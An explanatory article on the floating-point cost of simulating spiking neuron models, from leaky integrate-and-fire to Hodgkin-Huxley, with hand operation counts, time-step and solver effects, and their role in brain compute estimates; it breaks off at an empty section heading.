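# The computational cost of spiking neuron models, from integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin-Huxley, and its place in brain compute estimates

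## Neuron models, simulated time and floating-point operations

A spiking neuron model is a set of equations that describes how a nerve cell's voltage changes over time and when the cell signals to other cells. Neuroscientists simulate these models, singly or in large networks, to study how nervous tissue works. The models differ enormously in how much computation they need. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) estimated that the simplest needs about five arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time and the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1,200. An artificial neural network that imitates a detailed model of one cortical cell needs about 20 million operations per millisecond.

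These figures matter outside neuroscience because people use them to estimate how much computation the human brain performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He made the estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted it for forecasts of AI development. Making or checking such an estimate requires a figure for the computation needed to simulate one neuron, and that figure depends first on the neuron model used.

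### How a neuron turns input into spikes

A typical neuron has branching extensions, called dendrites, that collect signals from other cells and carry them to the cell body, or soma. A single long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's output away. The axon's branches end at synapses, the contact points with other cells. A neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others, according to the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues.

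The membrane potential is the difference in electrical potential between the inside of the cell and the fluid around it. It arises from ions, which are charged atoms. Proteins in the membrane called ion pumps push sodium ions out of the cell and potassium ions in, so that sodium is about fourteen times as concentrated outside as inside, and potassium about twenty-eight times as concentrated inside as outside. Other proteins, called ion channels, form pores that let particular ions flow back. According to the calculation in *Equilibrium potential*, a section of the same textbook, sodium alone would bring the membrane potential to about +67 millivolts (mV) and potassium alone to about −83 mV. A neuron without input rests between the two, at about −65 mV, where the pumps return as many ions as the channels let through.

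When a signal reaches a synapse, the end of the axon releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Ions flow through these channels and change the membrane potential, raising it at an excitatory synapse and lowering it at an inhibitory one. A single excitatory input raises the potential by about 1 mV, and the effect soon fades. The threshold for firing is 20 to 30 mV above rest, so about 20 to 50 inputs have to arrive within a short time to reach it. At the threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open and produce a spike, or action potential, a jump of about 100 mV in the membrane potential that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, and the cell cannot fire again for a moment afterwards.

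Because all the spikes of one neuron look much alike, Gerstner and colleagues conclude that a spike's shape carries no information and only the number and timing of spikes matter. The models that require the least computation rely on this by recording when a spike occurs and leaving out its shape.

### One step of simulated time

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit, with a capacitor that stores charge and a resistor through which the charge leaks away. The derivation in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from the same textbook, leads to one equation:

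τ × du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

Here u is the membrane potential, u_rest its resting value, I the input current and R the membrane resistance. The time constant τ, typically around 10 ms, sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets u to a lower value. Without the leak, every input would raise the voltage permanently. Naud and Gerstner use the leakless version only for teaching, because real neurons do not behave that way.

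The equation gives the rate at which u changes, so a computer has to calculate u from that rate in time steps, which are short intervals of simulated time. The simplest procedure, the forward Euler method, calculates the rate at the start of each step, treats it as constant throughout the step, and adds the resulting change to u.

Suppose the neuron starts at rest at −65 mV, τ is 10 ms, the input R × I is a steady 30 mV and the time step is 1 ms. The leak is zero at rest, so u first rises at 30/10 = 3 mV per millisecond and reaches −62 mV after one step. The leak is then 3 mV, so the rate drops to (30 − 3)/10 = 2.7 mV per millisecond, and the second step ends at −59.3 mV. If the threshold is −45 mV, u crosses it on the eleventh step, and the model records a spike and sets u to the reset value.

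This particular equation also has an exact solution, which gives −62.15 mV after the first millisecond. The Euler result is 0.15 mV too high because the true rate falls during the step. Ten steps of 0.1 ms reduce the error to about 0.014 mV but require ten times the computation.

### What a FLOP count measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Each Euler step above takes four FLOPs (a subtraction, an addition, a multiplication and another addition), plus a comparison with the threshold, if the program has already stored R × I and the ratio of time step to time constant.

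The measure for comparing neuron models is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to advance one model neuron by 1 ms of simulated time, however long the computer takes. Izhikevich ranked eleven models by this measure, using the forward Euler method and a time step short enough for reasonable accuracy in each. The result depends as much on the step length as on the equations. In that ranking, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 120 FLOPs per step and steps of 0.1 ms, which makes 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's comparison lists these totals under the heading "# of FLOPS", which means operations per simulated millisecond. Reading it as operations per second gives an error of a factor of 1,000.

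A FLOP count also groups together calculations that take different amounts of work. A processor adds two numbers in one operation but needs several to compute an exponential. Izhikevich assumed ten operations per exponential, and the Hodgkin-Huxley total depends on that assumption because the model's channel equations contain many exponentials, while the LIF step in the example contains none.

Memory traffic is a bigger omission. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* reports hand counts of the FLOPs and data transfers that one neuron requires for one second of activity. The ratio was roughly the same across models of very different detail, about 0.1 FLOPs per byte, so the computer moves about ten bytes for every operation. Processors can usually do far more arithmetic than that in the time it takes to fetch the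 data. A related performance analysis, *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), predicted that once a simulation uses all the parallel threads of a modern processor, memory bandwidth is very likely to limit its speed. The arithmetic units are then idle much of the time, and the machine delivers only part of its advertised FLOP/s.

Storage can also be a limit. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich, in a later whole-brain-scale simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so he had the program regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step. A count of FLOPs per neuron would not include this extra computation. Large simulations also spread the neurons over many processors, which have to send each other spikes and wait for them to arrive.

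Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and communication are adequate, and counts only the arithmetic. This simplification is reasonable for an estimate, but a computer whose FLOP/s rating matches the estimate may still be unable to run the simulation.

### The levels of detail

Most neuron models used in brain compute estimates fall into four levels of detail. Models at the first three levels are point neurons, which treat the whole cell as a single point with one voltage.

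- The leaky integrate-and-fire model supplies the minimum, a voltage that sums its input, leaks and triggers a spike at a fixed threshold.
- Adaptive and quadratic point neurons add a second variable that slows the firing under steady input, or a squared voltage term that delays spikes and lets the threshold shift with recent activity, or both, as in the Izhikevich model.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley (HH) model adds sodium and potassium channels that open and close with the voltage, so that the spike arises from the equations themselves and the parameters correspond to things a physiologist can measure.
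- Multicompartment models add space, dividing the cell into connected pieces with their own voltages and channels, so that they can represent what happens to a signal in the dendrites on its way to the soma.

The last level ranges from models with a few compartments to full reconstructions of the dendritic tree. The benchmark in *Asynchronous Branch-Parallel Simulation of Detailed Neuron Models* used reconstructed cells from the rodent cortex with 23 types of biological mechanism, described by 44 differential equations. Each cell took up 4 to 10 megabytes of memory. A hundred billion such cells, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, would need at least 400,000 terabytes. In the hand count of FLOPs and data mentioned above, the simplest and most detailed models differed by a factor of about 10,000.

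The lower levels remain in use partly because they take less computation, but also because they are easier to analyse. Gerstner, Naud and Paninski (2014), in *Nonlinear integrate-and-fire models*, note that detailed channel-based models can match electrical recordings very accurately but are hard to analyse because of their complexity. Many studies of networks and memory therefore use threshold models even where a computer could handle more detailed ones.

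### From one neuron to a network

Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, split the cost of a network simulation into the updating of neurons and the passing on of spikes. In the units used here, the FLOP/s needed to run a network in real time are:

total FLOP/s = neurons × 1,000 ms per second × FLOPs per neuron per ms + synapse term

synapse term = neurons × spikes per neuron per second × synapses per neuron × FLOPs per arriving spike

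Brette and colleagues consider a cortical neuron that fires once per second and has 10,000 synapses. If the neurons that send it input fire at the same rate, it receives 10,000 spikes per second. Processing a spike can be as simple as adding a number to the voltage, which takes one FLOP, so the synapse term is 10,000 FLOP/s. The neuron term is 5,000 FLOP/s for an LIF model and 1.2 million FLOP/s for an HH model. Synapses therefore account for two thirds of the total with the LIF model and less than one per cent with the HH model. At 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, the upper value that Carlsmith uses, the synapse term rises to a million FLOP/s, nearly as much as the HH neuron term.

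Computing time need not follow FLOPs exactly, but its main contributor also depends on the model. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* compared simulations of point neurons and found that handling spikes at synapses dominated the running time in one model and regularly updating neurons dominated it in another.

The neuron term counts an update for every neuron at every time step, whether or not it spikes, so updating the neurons takes as many operations in a silent network as in a busy one. With 1 ms steps, a neuron that fires once per second is updated 1,000 times in that second and produces no spike in 999 of the steps. The synapse term counts only the spikes that arrive. Brette and colleagues explain that this is possible when the effects of many synapses fade according to the same linear equation, because the program can then add them up in one shared variable. Some biologically important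 synapses do not obey a linear equation and cannot share a variable in this way, including those with NMDA receptors, which are common in the cortex. If each of the 10,000 synapses needed its own update every millisecond, the neuron would require 10 million synaptic updates per second instead of 10,000.

Programmers can also avoid the fixed clock with an event-driven simulation, which updates a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. This requires a formula for the neuron's state at any later moment, which the LIF model has and the HH model does not. The program also has to track which neuron will fire next, and in conventional versions the computation this takes per spike grows in proportion to the size of the network. *SparseProp* (2023) presents an algorithm that reduces this growth to the logarithm of the network size, multiplied by the number of synapses per neuron.

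In brain-like networks, updating neurons only when spikes arrive saves less computation than one would expect from their low firing rates, at least for cells with thousands of active synapses. A neuron that receives 10,000 spikes per second gets one every 0.1 ms on average, so an event-driven program would update it about as often as a clock-driven program with a time step of 0.1 ms.

### Simulating the biology and reproducing the function

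An estimate of "the computation the brain performs" may refer to the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology at some level of detail, or to that needed to reproduce its function, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. The computation needed for simulation has no natural upper limit, because a modeller can always add more detail, such as compartments, then chemical reactions, then single molecules.

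Carlsmith uses neuron models to estimate how much compute is enough to perform the brain's tasks. If a simulation at some level of detail would perform them, its FLOP/s are sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The same number of bricks will be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

The 5,000 FLOP/s needed to simulate an LIF neuron is a matter of arithmetic. Claiming that the same amount of compute could replace a real neuron also requires the biological assumption that nothing the LIF model omits affects what the brain can do.

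Simulating a circuit's neurons may take far more computation than reproducing its function. In the stomach of crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons generates the rhythms that drive the muscles, and single-compartment models of the HH type reproduce these rhythms well. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the circuit takes 36 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith suggests that a program could generate the rhythms directly, without neuron models, which would presumably take a tiny fraction of that computation. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told him that its biophysical mechanisms also ensure smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most computational models fail to capture. Whether the simpler program reproduces the circuit's function depends on whether these transitions are part of that function, and neuroscientists do not yet know what function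 most brain circuits perform.

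## Counting the operations in single-compartment models

The figures of 5,000 FLOP/s for an LIF neuron and 1.2 million FLOP/s for an HH neuron come from counts of 5 and 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Anyone can check these counts by hand, because a single-compartment (or point) neuron model takes only a few lines of code.

The hand counts below use forward Euler steps, as Izhikevich did. Each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division counts as one operation, as does the threshold comparison in models that reset. The counts leave out sign changes, and also any quantity that stays constant throughout a run, because the program computes it only once, at the start.

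### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

With its constants merged, the LIF equation becomes:

dv/dt = I + a − b × v

if v ≥ v_thresh, then v ← c

This is the equation from the previous section, where v is the membrane potential, a = u_rest/τ, b = 1/τ, and the input I is scaled in advance. When v reaches the threshold v_thresh, it resets to c.

With a time step of 1 ms, the new voltage is v + I + a − b × v. Computing this takes four operations, and comparing the result with the threshold brings the total to Izhikevich's figure of 5. A different time step would not change the count per step, because the program can build the step into the constants.

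Other counts of the same neuron range from four to seven. NeuroBench's *Neuron Operations Metric*, part of a benchmark for brain-inspired computing, uses a fixed count of four operations. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, also count five, although they do not mention a comparison in their counting rules. They count two operations per variable for the Euler update, which leaves three for the rate of change. Loyola-Jara, Fernández-Rodríguez and Baladron (2026), in *Evolving spiking neural networks*, count about seven without the threshold and reset, for a version of the neuron with a synaptic input that decays between spikes.

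Solving the LIF equation exactly takes four operations per time step, the same as the Euler approximation. BindsNET, a software library for simulating spiking networks, subtracts the resting potential from the membrane potential, multiplies the difference by a decay factor, exp(−dt/τ), where dt is the time step, and then adds the resting potential and the input. The program evaluates the exponential only once because dt and τ never change.

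### The quadratic and Izhikevich models

The quadratic integrate-and-fire model replaces the straight-line leak with a curve:

dv/dt = I + a × (v − v_rest) × (v − v_thresh)

Between the resting potential and the threshold, the product is negative, so v drifts back towards rest. Above the threshold, the product is positive and grows as v rises, so v accelerates into a spike. One update takes two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions. The comparison that triggers the reset brings the total to 7, which again matches Izhikevich's figure.

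The Izhikevich model adds a second variable:

dv/dt = 0.04 × v² + 5 × v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a × (b × v − u)

if v ≥ 30 mV, then v ← c and u ← u + d

The recovery variable u represents the slower processes that lower the voltage v after activity, namely the opening of potassium channels and the closing of sodium channels. The parameter a sets how fast u changes, and b sets how strongly it responds to v. After each spike, the model resets v to c and adds d to u. Izhikevich chose the constants 0.04, 5 and 140 so that v is in millivolts and time is in milliseconds.

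The 30 mV value is the peak of the spike. The threshold is much lower and depends on u, which changes with recent activity. With the standard settings for an excitatory cortical cell (a = 0.02, b = 0.2) and no input, the neuron rests at −70 mV with u at −14. If u stays there, a brief pulse has to raise v above −55 mV to start a spike.

| Part of the 1 ms update | Operations |
|---|---|
| 0.04 × v × v | 2 |
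| add 5 × v | 2 |
| add 140, subtract u, add I | 3 |
| add the result to v | 1 |
| a × (b × v − u) | 3 |
| add the result to u | 1 |
| compare v with 30 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** |

The total matches the published figure exactly, but it is not the smallest possible. Writing the new voltage as v × (0.04 × v + 6) + 140 − u + I takes six operations instead of eight and reduces the total to 11. Two programs can therefore use different numbers of operations to compute the same neuron, even with the same time step.

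Izhikevich's own program performs more operations than he counted. notebook.community's *Izhikevich's pulse-coupled network* reproduces the original 2003 code, which updates v in two steps of 0.5 ms, for numerical stability according to a comment in the code, and then updates u once. Each step for v takes nine operations because the program also multiplies by 0.5, so a full millisecond takes 18 operations for v, four for u and one for the comparison, or 23 in all. The program also uses the new v to calculate u. *izhikevich_neuron*, the documentation for a version of the model in the neuron-modelling language NESTML, lists this as a departure from the standard Euler method.

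This probably explains why some later papers report more than 13. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) gives a range of 13 to 26 operations per millisecond, and two complete updates would take 26. Loyola-Jara and colleagues count about 16 for a single Euler step, again without the threshold and reset. These differences are small for a brain compute estimate, because using 26 instead of 11 changes the neuron term by little more than a factor of two.

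### What adaptation adds

Under a steady input, the most common excitatory neurons in the mammalian cortex fire rapidly at first and then slow down. An LIF neuron cannot do this because its reset erases every trace of the previous spike, so all the intervals between spikes are the same. This slowing, called adaptation, requires at least one more variable, which rises at each spike and holds the voltage down as it slowly fades. In the Izhikevich model, this variable is u.

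The simplest version adds a potassium conductance g to the LIF model:

dv/dt = I + a − b × v + g × (d − v)

dg/dt = −g/τ_g

Each spike increases g by a fixed amount. g then decays with the time constant τ_g and pulls v towards d, a voltage below the threshold. The voltage update now takes seven operations and the decay of g takes two. The threshold comparison brings the total to 10, which is Izhikevich's figure for this model and twice his figure for the plain LIF model. Increasing g takes one more addition, but only when the neuron fires, so at a few spikes per second it is negligible beside a thousand updates per second.

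Generalised integrate-and-fire models typically add several currents that start at each spike and decay at different speeds, and some also have a threshold that moves with the voltage. All the equations are linear, so every exponential decay is a multiplication by a stored constant. Each extra current therefore adds two operations per step, one for its decay and one to include it in the voltage. A moving threshold adds about five. A neuron with two such currents and a moving threshold takes about 14 operations per step, with 4 for the basic model, 4 for the currents, 5 for the threshold and 1 for the comparison.

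The adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, is more expensive because its voltage equation contains an exponential that changes at every step:

C × dV/dt = −g_L × (V − E_L) + g_L × Δ × exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w × dw/dt = a × (V − E_L) − w

C is the membrane's capacitance, g_L the leak conductance and E_L the resting potential. The exponential term is tiny at rest and becomes large once V passes V_T, and Δ determines how sharply the spike begins. The adaptation variable w follows the voltage with strength a and time constant τ_w. When V reaches a cut-off, the model resets V and increases w by a fixed amount.

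Counted by hand, one update takes 14 ordinary operations, one exponential and one comparison, or 25 operations in total if the exponential counts as ten. Bossard and colleagues report about 28, and the difference comes from which constants a program combines in advance.

*Robust modulation of integrate-and-fire models* (2017) groups AdEx with the Izhikevich model and the generalised models as attempts to combine the computational efficiency of integrate-and-fire models with the physiological meaning of more detailed ones. AdEx takes about twice as many operations per step as the Izhikevich model. Bossard and colleagues assume a step of 0.1 ms for AdEx and 1 ms for the Izhikevich model, which gives 280 FLOPs per millisecond for AdEx and 13 for the Izhikevich model. Most of this difference comes from the time step.

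### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

The HH voltage equation adds up the currents that make the voltage rise and fall during a spike:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na × m³ × h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_L × (V − E_L)

The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each is a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current stops (E_Na, E_K or E_L). The constants g_Na, g_K and g_L are the maximum conductances.

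The variables m, h and n are fractions between 0 and 1, which describe how many of the channels' gates are open. In the model a sodium channel conducts only when three gates of type m and one of type h are open, hence the factor m³ × h. A potassium channel has four gates of type n. Each type of gate follows an equation of the same form, here for m:

dm/dt = α_m(V) × (1 − m) − β_m(V) × m

Closed gates open at the rate α and open gates close at the rate β. Both rates depend on the voltage, so they must be recalculated at every step. In the standard version of the model, with V in millivolts and a resting potential of −65 mV, the six rates, in units of ms⁻¹, are as follows.

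| Rate | Formula | Ordinary operations | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_m | 0.1(V + 40) / (1 − exp(−0.1(V + 40))) | 4 | 1 |
| β_m | 4 exp(−(V + 65)/18) | 3 | 1 |
| α_h | 0.07 exp(−(V + 65)/20) | 3 | 1 |
| β_h | 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1(V + 35))) | 4 | 1 |
| α_n | 0.01(V + 55) / (1 − exp(−0.1(V + 55))) | 5 | 1 |
| β_n | 0.125 exp(−(V + 65)/80) | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **22** | **6** |

Division by a fixed number such as 18 counts as multiplication by a stored constant, and 0.1(V + 40) counts once although it appears twice.

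The rest of the step is ordinary arithmetic. Each of the three gates takes four operations for its rate of change and two for the Euler update, or 18 in total. In the voltage equation, the sodium current takes six operations, the potassium current five and the leak two. Subtracting these currents from the input takes three more and the Euler update two, so the voltage equation also takes 18.

One step of the HH model needs 22 + 18 + 18 = 58 ordinary operations and six exponentials. If each exponential counts as ten operations, the total is 118, two fewer than Izhikevich's figure of 120. The HH model needs no comparison because it has no reset, but a network simulation has to add one to detect spikes and pass them on.

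The gates also rule out Izhikevich's 1 ms step for this calculation. At rest, about 5 per cent of the m gates are open. If the voltage jumps to 0 mV, as it does during a spike, their opening rate α_m is about 4.1 per millisecond. A 1 ms Euler step would then raise m, the fraction of these gates that are open, from 0.05 to 3.9, but a fraction cannot exceed 1. With the 0.1 ms step that Izhikevich used for the HH model, m rises to 0.44, which is within the possible range.

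### How many operations an exponential takes

A typical program writes exp(x) as a power of two, which takes almost no work to compute in binary arithmetic, times the exponential of a small remainder, which it approximates with a polynomial. Finding the remainder takes about three operations. A polynomial of degree five takes ten more, for a total of about 13, and is accurate to a few parts in a million. Full double precision, about sixteen decimal digits, needs a polynomial of roughly degree twelve and about 27 operations in total.

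Izhikevich's allowance of ten is therefore at the low end of the realistic range. The table shows how other allowances change the hand count for the HH model.

| Operations per exponential | FLOPs per HH step | FLOPs per simulated ms at 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 640 |
| 10 | 118 | 1,180 |
| 13 | 136 | 1,360 |
| 27 | 220 | 2,200 |

The HH figure varies by a factor of about 3.4 depending on how exponentials are counted, even with the same model and time step. The counts for the LIF, quadratic and Izhikevich models do not change, because these models evaluate no exponentials during a run. Counting each exponential as 27 operations rather than one therefore widens the gap between the HH model and these three.

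At ten operations each, the six exponentials account for 60 of the HH model's 120 operations, or half, although Bossard and colleagues write that exponentials account for the bulk. The rest are the powers, products and sums in the other equations. Bossard and colleagues also count a division as four operations rather than one. The HH rates contain three divisions by quantities that change, so this would add nine operations to the hand count, a much smaller change than would come from any plausible revision of the number of operations counted per exponential.

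A program can also avoid calculating exponentials during the run. The six rates depend only on the voltage, so the program can calculate them in advance for a fine grid of voltages and look them up at each step. Without the rate formulas, each step takes 36 operations, plus two to find the right place in the grid. This reduces the count from 118 to 38, or 380 per millisecond. But the processor has to read six values from memory at each step, which a FLOP count does not include, and the rates are slightly inaccurate unless the program interpolates between grid points.

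### Izhikevich's comparison

Izhikevich compared the models' costs with the range of behaviour they could produce. He listed twenty firing features of real neurons, nearly all of them responses to simple pulses of current. Some neurons fire steadily for as long as the input lasts, others fire once when it starts, and others fire in bursts. Some respond best to input at a particular frequency. A neuron may also fire when an inhibitory input ends, or switch between silence and continuous firing after a single pulse. Some of these features exclude each other, so no neuron should show all twenty at once. The test is whether a model can produce each feature with suitable parameters.

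The table below gives the time step and operation count behind each of his figures. The fifth column shows the figures recalculated with a time step of 0.1 ms for every model.

| Model | Time step (ms) | FLOPs per step | FLOPs per simulated ms | FLOPs per ms at 0.1 ms steps | Firing features, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 | 70 | 6 |
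| Integrate-and-fire-or-burst | 1 | 9–13 | 9–13 | 90–130 | adds bursting |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | adds adaptation |
| Resonate-and-fire | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | adds resonance |
| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 13 | 130 | 20 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 0.25 | 18 | 72 | 180 | no bursting |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 0.25 | 30 | 120 | 300 | 20 in principle |
| Wilson | 0.25 | 45 | 180 | 450 | 20 in principle |
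| Morris-Lecar | 0.1 | 60 | 600 | 600 | bursting only with an extra equation |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 20 in principle |

*Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* lists three features of the LIF model: steady firing, a firing rate that rises with the input, and the summing of inputs over time. The quadratic model uses two more operations and adds a delay before the spike, a threshold that depends on recent activity, and the ability to switch between rest and continuous firing. The Izhikevich model uses six more operations than the quadratic model and covers all the remaining features.

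Izhikevich concluded that the LIF model is "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is to prove mathematical results. His comparison supports this judgement if the twenty features matter to the question being studied. It also favours his own model, which he designed to produce such firing patterns. The comparison counts a feature as present if a model can produce the general pattern, so a high score does not mean the model predicts when a particular cell will fire.

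In three of the rows, it is uncertain what the model can do "in principle". For some features, Izhikevich believed that suitable parameters existed but could not find them in a reasonable time. The Hindmarsh-Rose figure assumes that someone has found the right functions for a cortical neuron and that they are simple polynomials. He called this optimistic and said it might never be achieved. The HH model has rather limited behaviour with its original parameters and shows the full range only after tuning.

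On this checklist, the HH model does no better than the Izhikevich model, despite requiring 92 times the computation. Its advantage is that physiologists can measure its parameters, such as the maximum conductance of the sodium channels. A modeller can simulate a drug that blocks some of those channels by reducing g_Na, whereas the Izhikevich model has no parameter for sodium channels alone.

### How much of the gap comes from the time step

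In Izhikevich's comparison, the HH model requires 240 times as many operations as the LIF model. It uses 120 operations per step to the LIF model's 5, a ratio of 24, and takes 10 times as many steps per millisecond. Bossard and colleagues also separate these two factors and note that detailed models need both more operations per step and more steps.

The factor of 24 comes from the additional equations and the exponentials. If each exponential counted as one operation, Izhikevich's count of 120 would fall to 66, about 13 times the LIF figure. Counting ten operations per exponential multiplies this by 1.8. The 240-fold gap is therefore the product of roughly 13 for the additional equations, 1.8 for the exponentials and 10 for the shorter step.

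The time step accounts for even more of the difference in other comparisons. The HH model takes 92 times as many operations per millisecond as the Izhikevich model but only about nine times as many per step. With a common step of 0.1 ms, which a network simulation might use for all its neurons, the operation counts in the table span a factor of 24 instead of 240. Simulating an LIF neuron then takes 50,000 FLOP/s, ten times the figure in most estimates.

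Izhikevich chose each model's time step by judgement, without a common limit on the error. He used steps of 0.1 or 0.25 ms for models that trace the whole shape of the spike, and 1 ms for models with a reset. The Wilson model's designer suggested steps of 0.1 ms, but Izhikevich found that 0.25 ms caused no significant loss of precision, so he counted 180 operations per millisecond for it instead of 450. Bossard and colleagues adopt his steps for the LIF, Izhikevich and HH models but describe them as one illustrative scenario, not as limits on accuracy or stability. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found that the HH and Izhikevich models needed similar amounts of computation when both had to be accurate.

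Map-based neuron models have no built-in time step in milliseconds. They calculate the next state directly from the present one, without a differential equation, and the modeller decides afterwards how much time a step represents. *Phase diagrams and dynamics of a computationally efficient map-based neuron model* compares the work that one such model, KTzLog, and the Izhikevich model need to return to rest after a spike. KTzLog took 136 steps and about 1,632 FLOPs, while the Izhikevich model took 1,158 steps and about 15,054 FLOPs. KTzLog used 12 FLOPs per step and the Izhikevich model 13, so nearly all of the ninefold difference comes from the number of steps. The paper's preferred measure is processor cycles per step, which include work that a FLOP count misses.

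### The cost of the input current

The counts so far treat the input I as already available. If each arriving spike only changes the voltage, the synapse term covers the operations needed. In many models, each spike instead opens a conductance that fades over several milliseconds, and the program must update this conductance at every step, whether or not a spike arrives.

Bossard and colleagues estimate that one excitatory and one inhibitory conductance together add about eight operations per neuron per step. This raises the count by 7 per cent for an HH neuron and from 5 to 13 for an LIF neuron, which equals the count for the Izhikevich model without these conductances. The exact number added depends on the receptor types and on how the program calculates the decay.

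An estimate that uses 5 FLOPs per millisecond for the LIF model therefore assumes very simple synapses as well as a very simple neuron. Anyone checking such an estimate needs to know whether it includes the operations for fading inputs in the neuron term, in the synapse term or in neither.

### Reusing the figures with the right unit

*Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*, a 2026 survey, still uses Izhikevich's counts. Under the heading "Number of FLOPs", it lists 7 for the quadratic model, 13 for the Izhikevich model, 120 for Hindmarsh-Rose, 180 for Wilson and 600 for Morris-Lecar. It notes that the numbers may vary between implementations, but the heading doesn't give a time span. Simulating a Hindmarsh-Rose neuron for 1 ms takes 120 operations, as does simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for a single 0.1 ms step. A reader who mistakes the Hodgkin-Huxley figure for operations per millisecond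 will therefore underestimate the computation by a factor of ten.

Other papers have attached a different unit to the figures. *Josephson junction simulation of neurons* (2010), which proposes a superconducting circuit that behaves like a neuron, lists them as FLOPs per action potential, with 5 for integrate-and-fire and 1,200 for HH. These figures cover only the millisecond or so that a spike lasts, but the computer also has to simulate the time between spikes. An HH neuron that fires once per second therefore takes 1.2 million FLOPs per spike, a thousand times the listed figure.

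The design study *BrainFreeze*, also about superconducting hardware, treats a simulated millisecond as one neuron update and multiplies Izhikevich's figures by each system's spike rate. This gives a rough idea of how much work different chips do. For a brain whose neurons each fire once per second, however, it would give 1,200 FLOP/s per HH neuron instead of 1.2 million. With a hundred billion neurons, the neuron term would be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, when the correct result is about 10¹⁷.

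## Choosing the time step and the solver

Longer time steps can make the operation count per simulated millisecond almost arbitrarily small, so a count means little without a stated accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the exact solution of the model's equations, not to the behaviour of a real cell.

Plesser (2024), in *Accelerating spiking neural network simulations with PymoNNto and PymoNNtorch*, examined a comparison of simulation programs that went wrong for this reason. The developers of two new simulators had timed them against other programs on a network of LIF neurons and noticed that NEST produced slightly fewer spikes than the rest. Plesser traced the difference to the solver. The time constant was 10 ms and the step was 1 ms. NEST multiplies the voltage by exp(−0.1), about 0.905, at each step, which is exact if the input is constant during the step. The other programs used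 forward Euler, which multiplies by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With random input and no connections between the neurons, the exact method gave 9.9 spikes per second and forward Euler gave 10.9.

Both methods take four operations per step, so forward Euler saved no computation. Its decay factor of 0.9 is exact for a time constant of 9.5 ms, so the Euler programs in effect simulated a neuron with a faster leak than intended. The 10 per cent difference in firing rate would hardly have changed the running times, but Plesser argues that a benchmark is meaningless until its designers define the precision they want and confirm that the programs give statistically equivalent results.

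Rotter and Diesmann published NEST's method, exact integration, in 1999. It works for any linear equation with constant coefficients, so it covers the LIF neuron and exponentially decaying synaptic currents. It does not work for the squared voltage in the Izhikevich model or the voltage-dependent channels in the HH model.

### Spikes that fall between steps

The order of a solver describes how fast its error falls as the step gets shorter. Forward Euler is first-order, so a step ten times shorter reduces its error about tenfold. The same change reduces the error of a second-order method about a hundredfold and that of a fourth-order method about ten-thousandfold. The usual higher-order solvers are the Runge-Kutta methods, which calculate the rate of change at several points within each step and average the results. The second-order version (RK2) needs two of these calculations and the fourth-order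 version (RK4) needs four, so each step takes roughly two or four times as many operations as an Euler step.

A network simulation loses this advantage if it records every spike at the end of the step in which it occurs, because the spike time can then be wrong by up to a full step, whatever the solver. Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*, showed that this reduces RK2 to first-order accuracy. They restored second-order accuracy by interpolating linearly between the voltages at the start and end of the step to estimate when the neuron crossed the threshold, then correcting the synaptic conductances accordingly. The extra operations are needed only when a neuron spikes.

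In a model with a reset, the delay also carries over to the next spike, because the voltage starts rising again too late. In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) drove an LIF neuron with a constant current that made it fire about 70 times per second. With 0.1 ms steps, all seven spikes in the first 100 ms came within 2 ms of the correct times. With 1 ms steps, the neuron fired only six times, and the spikes matched the correct ones hardly better than chance. Exponential Euler, which is exact for this neuron, did no better than forward Euler. The error came from the reset, because with 1 ms steps every interval between spikes has to be a whole number of milliseconds, and the delays add up.

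### Why the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs short steps

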